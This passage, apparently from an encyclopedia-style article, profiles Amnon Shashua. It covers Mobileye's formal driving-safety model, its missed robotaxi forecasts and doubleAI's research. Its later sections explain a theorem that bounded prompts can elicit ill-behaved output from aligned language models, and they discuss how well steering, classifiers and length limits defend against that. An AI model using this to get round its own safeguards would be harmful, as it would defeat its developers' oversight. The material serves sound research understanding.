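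That sequence does not fit neatly into Shashua's division of driving into sensing and planning, because the failure occurred between them, in the step where a system interprets detections as a person moving in some direction. RSS also depends on that step, but it would at least have made the car respond to anyone close enough to step into its path, without waiting for a confident prediction.

In May 2018 a Mobileye test car ran a red light in Jerusalem with a television crew on board. Nobody was hurt. Shashua said the car's cameras had seen the red light correctly, but the crew's wireless equipment had interfered with a transponder on the traffic light, and the car had trusted the transponder over its cameras.

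### Traffic flow and recorded driving

*Vision Zero*, a paper that Shashua published with Shalev-Shwartz and Shammah in January 2019, proposes putting RSS into ordinary cars with human drivers. It claims that this would prevent almost all accidents at a mild cost per car and without reducing traffic throughput, contrary to a common worry that cars obeying formal safety rules would clog the roads. The paper is named after the policy, begun in Sweden, of eliminating road deaths, which cities often pursue by lowering speed limits.

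Existing emergency braking systems brake hard only when a crash is close, because braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The paper's alternative, automatic preventive braking, slows the car gently as soon as it comes inside the RSS distance and releases the brakes once the gap is safe again. A false alarm then does little harm, so the system can act early.

How much traffic a lane can carry under RSS depends on the parameters. For cars 5 m long driving at 30 m/s, the strict setting's 55 m gap allows about 1,800 cars per lane per hour, and the loose setting's 21 m gap allows about 4,100. American highway engineers put the capacity of a good freeway lane at around 2,400, so the strict setting would hold flow a quarter below that, while the loose one would not limit it. Flow under the strict setting is highest at about 43 km/h, at around 2,250 cars an hour. In a human-driven car, the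 strict setting would also brake against the driver for much of a busy commute, because many people follow at about one second. A maker could loosen the parameters to keep customers happy, but this would give up part of the protection.

Researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai, some of them working with co-authors from Intel, have tried to choose the RSS parameters from data. They took episodes of close following and of other cars cutting in from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary people driving instrumented cars. They then used a search algorithm to find parameter values that did well on these episodes. In simulation, a car using those values was safer than both the human drivers and adaptive cruise control.

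A regulator can use such studies to learn what values are realistic on Shanghai's roads, though the same values may not be realistic elsewhere. Shashua's own objection to testing planning on recordings, that recorded traffic can't react to the car, also applies to these studies. It matters less here than for merging, because a driver who has just cut in pays little attention to the car behind.

### Eyes on and eyes off

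The usual scale for classifying automated cars runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and comes from SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver may do something else but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the car needs no human backup within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

In a February 2023 essay listed in Mobileye's *From our CEO*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz proposed classifying consumer cars by what the person inside has to do. Their four categories are eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off and no driver. For eyes-off driving, they also require the car to be able to bring itself to a safe stop if the human doesn't respond.

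They argue that a buyer can understand these names without reading a standard. Level 2 covers both a car that keeps its lane and distance on a highway while the driver holds the wheel and a car that drives from door to door with the driver's hands off the wheel. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 sounds like any other, but at that step responsibility shifts away from the driver. Shashua said in the 2024 interview that a company that has let a driver work on a smartphone can't hold him responsible for a crash. The supplier and the carmaker then have to divide the liability, and the system has to be much more reliable than human drivers.

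The names describe drivers' duties more clearly than the SAE levels do, but a clearer name doesn't ensure that drivers perform them. Eyes-on/hands-off means that a person watches a machine that rarely needs help, and people do this badly, as the Florida crash showed. Mobileye still uses the old terms alongside the new ones. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company's account of his address at the annual technology show in Las Vegas, mixes "eyes-on" and "eyes-off" with L2++, L3 and L4. It also uses "mind-off" for driving in which the car needs help so seldom that the person can forget about the road.

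### Forecasts and what happened

According to the same address, the formal safety layer is now in the "fast" part of Mobileye's system, which makes reflexive decisions many times a second. A "slow" part, built on a model that handles both images and language, interprets unusual scenes and advises the planner but never controls the car. This is close to the supervisor arrangement that Hasuo recommends.

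Shashua's predictions about when such cars would carry people have a poor record.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | With BMW and Intel: fully automated cars in production by 2021 | No such car in 2021 |
| October 2018 | With Volkswagen: robotaxi service in Israel, starting in 2019 and growing to full scale by 2022 | No commercial service by 2022 |
| January 2022 | With the Chinese carmaker Zeekr: a Level 4 car for consumers in 2024 | Zeekr's cars stayed eyes-on |
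| February 2024 | Eyes-off systems in about two years; nine models and thousands of robotaxi vans in 2026 | Eyes-off system still unlaunched in July 2026; vans in testing |
| October 2025 | Driverless robotaxi business to begin in 2026 | Moved to the second half of 2027 |
| July 2026 | First commercial launch with Volkswagen, in Florida, by year's end | No sign of a launch by December 5 |

The nine models in the 2024 forecast were to use Chauffeur, Mobileye's eyes-off system for highways. In Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Shashua still listed Chauffeur among upcoming launches. The robotaxis are electric ID. Buzz vans. Volkswagen builds them with Mobileye's system installed, and its subsidiary MOIA will operate them. Mobileye (2025) forecast that the driverless business would begin in 2026.

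Part of the slippage is a change in what counts as a launch. On the first-quarter call, Mobileye said that paying passengers would at first ride with a safety driver, who would stay until the system reached a required level of performance. The service promised for Florida would therefore launch with a human at the wheel. On the July call, Shashua said that driverless testing would begin early in 2027 and driverless commercial service in the second half of that year. He also said, "we believe that we've solved all the problems."

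The Los Angeles launch date also moved. Popa (2026), in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, reported on July 16 that MOIA was giving free rides in Hamburg with safety operators, and that American launches through Uber and the shuttle operator Beep would follow later in the year. Uber is the partner in Los Angeles and Beep the partner in Orlando. A week later, Shashua said the Orlando launch was on track and put the Los Angeles launch in 2027.

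The latest official statement came on October 29, when Shashua cited permits and public deployments as progress toward commercialization, "with driver-out performance remaining a critical milestone" (Globes, *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3*, 2026). Neither Mobileye nor Volkswagen appears to have announced paid rides in Orlando since, though the forecast's deadline is still a few weeks away. Waymo already operates in Orlando, and Greenberg reported on December 3 that the company had opened accounts there for teenagers riding without an adult (*Orlando is now one of just 8 cities to launch Waymo*, 2026).

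Volkswagen's plans are also uncertain. Herger (2026), in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?*, questions the company's commitment and recalls that it spent heavily on Argo AI, its self-driving venture with Ford, before the partners closed it. When an analyst asked about Volkswagen's restructuring in July, Shashua called the relationship robust but said he knew no more than the public about how the changes would affect the robotaxi program.

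Mobileye plans to run its own robotaxi service rather than depend on carmakers alone, as Popa (2026) reported in June in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*. Shashua expects each car to earn about $125,000 a year and to cost less than $100,000 to buy and equip. He used to prefer the less risky business of supplying technology to others, but says the results of Waymo and its rivals changed his mind. In its own service, Mobileye could not share liability for a crash with a carmaker operating the fleet.

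## Shashua on language models, superintelligence and regulation

Shashua, who tries to guarantee good behavior in self-driving cars, helped prove that under certain conditions nobody can guarantee it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. The proof appears in a paper he co-wrote, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). Alignment means making an AI system behave as its designers and users intend. Companies mostly align a chatbot by training it further after it has learned from a huge body of text, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

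### Why weakening a behavior is not enough

The paper treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed anything. Each sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behavior, such as politeness, and the model's alignment is its average score. Good training makes α very small.

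A prompt changes the weights. Text that is more typical of the ill-behaved source raises that source's weight, in the way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, then after n sentences they are roughly α e^(βn), and the ill-behaved part takes over once n passes log(1/α)/β. Theorem 1 makes this exact. Let γ be a negative number that the ill-behaved part's average score never exceeds. Then for any α above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and it need be no longer than

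(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Training that weakens a behavior without removing it therefore leaves some prompt that can bring it out.

The guaranteed length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing α adds little to it. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With those values of β, making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences. Starting every conversation with instructions to behave well lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the length of those instructions. A model's own refusals also help it stay well behaved, because they become part of the text it is continuing. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences.

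Removing a behavior completely is nearly impossible, because a language model gives almost any string of words some probability. But the theorem also requires a part of the model that stays ill-behaved whatever text comes before, and that remains distinguishable from the rest as the text grows. If training taught a model to recover from any bad start, no such part would exist and the theorem would not apply.

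Nobody knows how to extract the true components from a real model, so the researchers tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the opposite behavior and used it as a stand-in. The original's average score dropped at about three sentences, roughly where the theory predicted. β was about five times smaller in a version without alignment training. The researchers therefore conjecture that such training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out.

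Later work has narrowed the theorem's practical reach without refuting it. The theorem applies to a model with fixed weights that always has to answer. In 2025, Anthropic put separate filters, called "constitutional classifiers", around a model, and the success rate of attacks in automated tests fell from 86% to 4.4%. A filter can block every answer, which the best-of-n method in the theorem cannot do. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between a model's reward and its drift from the original model, and finds that best-of-n comes close to it. That result concerns average behavior, and by the 2023 theorem best-of-n still fails against the worst prompt.

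### The price of steering

Wolf and colleagues concluded that developers should look at methods that control a model while it runs. In one such method, steering, researchers find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates, for example, harmless answers from harmful ones, and add a vector in that direction at each layer. In earlier experiments, steering had cut the success rate of attacks from 50% to under 15%, but it made the models somewhat less useful.

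Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, again with Shashua, worked out the price. If B₀ is the model's average score without steering and r is the strength of the steering, the new score is at least

tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀),

where Δ measures how cleanly the vector separates good answers from bad, and λ converts strength into effect at the last layer. Over most of its range this rises about linearly with r. Helpfulness, defined as the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly, falls with r². The reason is that the vector acts as random noise on unrelated answers. A little noise favors the right answer about as often as the wrong one, so the first-order effects cancel and only a second-order loss remains. Halving the strength thus halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, which makes light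 steering a good bargain. Heavy steering drives helpfulness toward zero.

To test this, the researchers steered a model without alignment training toward "harmless" and "not racist" answers, and measured how well it still answered knowledge questions and wrote code. Both curves had the predicted shape. Their estimates of Δλ ranged from 0.1 to 3, so the steering strength needed for a given gain can differ thirtyfold. Anthropic found similar trends when it steered Claude 3 Sonnet.

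The 2024 paper also proves that strong enough steering yields an aligned answer under any attack. This is consistent with the 2023 theorem because that theorem assumes a fixed model, which steering changes, and because the strength needed depends on the attack. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0.9 takes a Δλr of about 2.0. If a prompt has first pushed the score down to −0.999, it takes 5.3, and the loss of helpfulness is nearly seven times as large, as long as that loss stays quadratic. Together, the two papers imply that the necessary strength grows in proportion to the length of the hostile prompt, so resisting longer attacks makes the model less useful.

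### Adding structure and checks

Shashua tries to make language models reliable much as he approaches cars, by surrounding the learned part with structure. He co-authored AI21's 2022 paper on MRKL systems, which route each part of a question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a language model. In a 2023 AI21 paper on in-context retrieval, simply placing relevant documents in front of the model's input improved predictions as much as making the model two to three times larger.

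Two theoretical papers by Wies, Levine and Shashua help explain why such methods work. One proves that a network can learn some problems when its training data includes the intermediate results, even though it can't feasibly learn them from final answers alone. An example is deciding whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. The other paper studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the model's training data was a mixture of many tasks, the examples only have to identify which task is meant. The alignment theorem adapts this proof, so the same property makes language models easy to instruct and easy to misuse.

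By late 2024 Shashua wanted to do more than improve prompts. Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, and that humanity's greatest achievements often come from people with deep expertise in one field. They call doubleAI's goal of specialist-level reasoning "artificial expert intelligence".

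They argue that errors accumulate in existing models. If each step of an argument is wrong with a fixed probability ε, a chain of k steps is right with probability about e^(−kε). At a 1% error rate, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Formal logic avoids this because every step is certain, but it covers only narrow domains such as games and theorem proving. They propose a third approach, modeled on the scientific method, in which each step is tested on examples until its error rate is low enough for the length of the chain.

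"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct," the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework for learning from examples. In PAC reasoning, one part of the system, the actor, proposes possible next steps, each with a test that can tell whether its output is correct. Another part, the critic, runs the tests on random inputs and keeps only the steps that always pass. If there are at most N proposals for each step and at most k steps, then

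m ≥ (2k/ε) × log(Nk/δ)

random inputs are enough to make the whole chain wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases, with confidence 1 − δ. For 100 steps, 1,000 proposals per step, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, that comes to about 320,000 inputs. This is affordable for a computer program, but hardly for a chemistry experiment. A system that can't find steps that pass should answer "I don't know."

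The guarantee also assumes a correct test for every step and a "decomposition oracle" that confirms that steps meeting their specifications would together solve the original problem. The paper leaves both to be worked out for each field. The oracle addresses the same gap as the remainder term in Shashua's 2016 analysis of modular driving systems, which covered crashes that happen even though every module worked correctly. Because the error rate is an average over random inputs, the guarantee doesn't protect against an input that someone has chosen to cause an error.

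Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2025 paper *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* describes reasoning as a search through a tree of possible steps, and argues that common training methods fail on hard problems partly because written solutions leave out the dead ends. Their proposed "Diligent Learner" explores one path, checks it with a validator, and learns to back up to an earlier point when the path fails. For example, a model that finds the right next step half the time completes 30 steps without an error about once in a billion attempts. If it can recognize each wrong step and retry, it needs about 60 tries in all. The paper proves that the method learns efficiently, assuming that the model can learn where to back up to and that it has a reasonable chance of proposing a correct next step, though the second assumption may be the harder one to meet on a truly new problem.

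### What doubleAI has shown

Shashua's company doubleAI announced in October 2026 that it had solved a 38-year-old mathematical problem. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* (2026) called it the "longest path problem," which means finding the longest route through a network without visiting any point twice. But the article's figures, an improvement in a constant from 4/3 to 1.6, are for a different problem, about the shortest loops in a network.

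*A Tight Space Lower Bound for Pivot-Based Distance Oracles* (2026), a computer science paper that builds on the result, gives the exact statement. In a d-regular graph, every point has d neighbors. A graph's girth is the length of its shortest loop. doubleAI's system, Double Agent, found an explicit construction of arbitrarily large d-regular graphs whose girth is at least (8/5) log n minus a constant, where n is the number of points and the logarithm is to base d − 1. The previous record, from 1988, had 4/3 in place of 8/5. No such graph can have a girth much above 2 log n, because the branches leading out from any point would run out of new points to reach. With d = 3 and a million points, ignoring the constants, the old construction guarantees a girth of about 27, the new one guarantees about 32, and the upper limit is about 40.

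This is the first progress in 38 years, but the conjecture that graphs can reach the ceiling to within a constant remains open. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап бросил вызов гигантам ИИ-индустрии в решении математических задач* (2026), the system checked its construction in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and a human scientist set the direction of the search.

doubleAI's result cost less than $2,000. Globes put that at several thousand times less than OpenAI had spent on comparable problems, which fits OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, where it used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. But doubleAI's result does not look unusually cheap next to 722 other OpenAI studies that the same article reports, in which an average solution took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

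doubleAI's other main result is in engineering. In March 2026 it announced that its WarpSpeed system had rewritten every kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) in cuGraph, Nvidia's library for analyzing networks, and made them 3.6 times faster on average. Schweiger (2026), in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code*, reported that more than half of the kernels became over twice as fast and that the code is on GitHub for anyone to use. Globes later reported that the system had made an Nvidia library 3.5 times faster and found many faults in it. This may be the same result, although Globes dated it to June.

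In October, doubleAI unveiled Maxwell, a product that adapts how software runs on a processor without altering the source code. According to Globes' *Amnon Shashua’s doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026), Maxwell's "verifier" lets through only code it has proved correct. However, Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) reported in August that the company was progressing more slowly than planned and that Shashua wanted to return to intensive research to speed it up.

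### From broad AI to an "AlphaGo Zero moment"

Shashua once predicted that "broad AI," a stage between narrow tools and artificial general intelligence (AGI), would arrive within the decade. As language models improved, he became more critical of them. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors argued that even the new reasoning models lacked intelligence in an important sense, because they searched for answers when given a problem but did not learn from it.

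In March 2026 he wrote more bluntly that AI's successes in mathematics and programming contests relied on "three hidden crutches": plentiful training data, easy verification and short chains of reasoning. "Remove even one — and it collapses." He said that scaling alone would not overcome this, and that coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had failed badly at the task WarpSpeed had just completed.

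By the end of November he was describing that autumn's AI proofs as an "AlphaGo Zero moment" for mathematics, after the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that Valiant posed in 1979, impressed him most. He called it "extraordinary out-of-the-box thinking" in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) and said that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools it used.

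This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in March. Claude's article on the proof sets out a long chain of reasoning over 70 pages, and the model did not collapse. Of the three crutches, verification has held up best, and Shashua now emphasizes it himself. He told a conference in October that intelligence consists of an intuitive part, which searches among ideas, and a part that verifies. In the Hebrew version of the November interview, *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על* ("We are facing superintelligence"; Gilead, 2026), he explained that the lack of absolute verification keeps the revolution, for now, from spreading to software, physics and chemistry.

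Go and formal mathematics do share this feature, since a computer can determine with certainty whether a game is won or a proof is valid. Software shares it only partly, because a verifier such as Maxwell's can prove that fast code does the same thing as slow code, but not that the slow code did what its users wanted. Mathematics has a milder version of this problem. According to NEWSru.co.il, mathematicians complain that an AI's Lean proof doesn't always match the explanation it writes for human readers.

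Shashua also expects AI to move into humanoid robots. He argues that these robots, much like self-driving cars, must perceive their surroundings, anticipate what people will do and act safely near them. Mobileye agreed on these grounds to buy Mentee Robotics for $900 million in January 2026. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Shashua was chief executive of Mobileye and also co-founder, chairman and a major shareholder of Mentee. Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, had co-founded Mentee too. Mobileye answered that Shashua had recused himself and that independent directors and Intel, the largest shareholder, had approved the deal. Recusal kept him out of the vote, but the strategy that made a robot maker look like a natural purchase was largely his own. Mentee did not plan series production before 2028, so outsiders had little revenue by which to judge the price.

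### Dangers, jobs and regulation

Shashua's most careful treatment of AI risk is a 2020 paper with Shalev-Shwartz and Shammah, *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. It distinguishes ordinary errors from "strategic" misalignment, in which a system pursues the goal its designers specified and causes a catastrophe they did not want. They argue that a definition covering both would make all technology count as unsafe. They prove that most learning algorithms then in use did not have the strategic problem, but warn that careless use of the same technology could create it. Shashua has raised the same concern about AGI, which might exploit a badly designed reward function. He has also warned that bots could harm democracy.

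He has suggested limiting the length of conversations as one safeguard. The reasoning, from the 2023 paper, is that a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to misalign, so limits on length "may serve as guardrails in theory." The paper's own estimates make this look unpromising. Even at the low end of the range for β, a limit of 100 sentences could exclude the attacks guaranteed by the theorem only if α were below 10^(−200), whereas the estimates for Llama lie between about 10^(−8) and 10^(−13). The theorem also gives only a length that is sufficient for an attack, so it doesn't rule out shorter ones.

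The aims of Shashua's company, doubleAI, are a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than any forecast. The company targets fields where expertise is scarce and expensive, so its success would first affect highly paid specialists, including the engineers who tune code for graphics processors.

His clearest recent request to government is for money. At the same October conference, reported in Globes' *Shashua: Israel must invest in AI infrastructure to compete* (2026), he said that innovation in computer science used to require only brainpower, but AI also needs enormous computing resources. Israel could build a national supercomputer or subsidize computing for companies, but so far he saw "no concrete steps on the ground," and many Israeli founders were setting up in the United States, where the capital is. He has an obvious interest in such subsidies, but his point about the cost of computing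 doesn't depend on that interest. However, doubleAI's $2,000 result fits poorly with that point.

Shashua appears to have taken no public position on the 2026 calls to slow the development of advanced AI. The 2023 alignment paper mentions calls at the time to halt work on language models until people better understood how to control them. It calls the need for reliable alignment methods "pressing" but neither supports nor opposes a halt.
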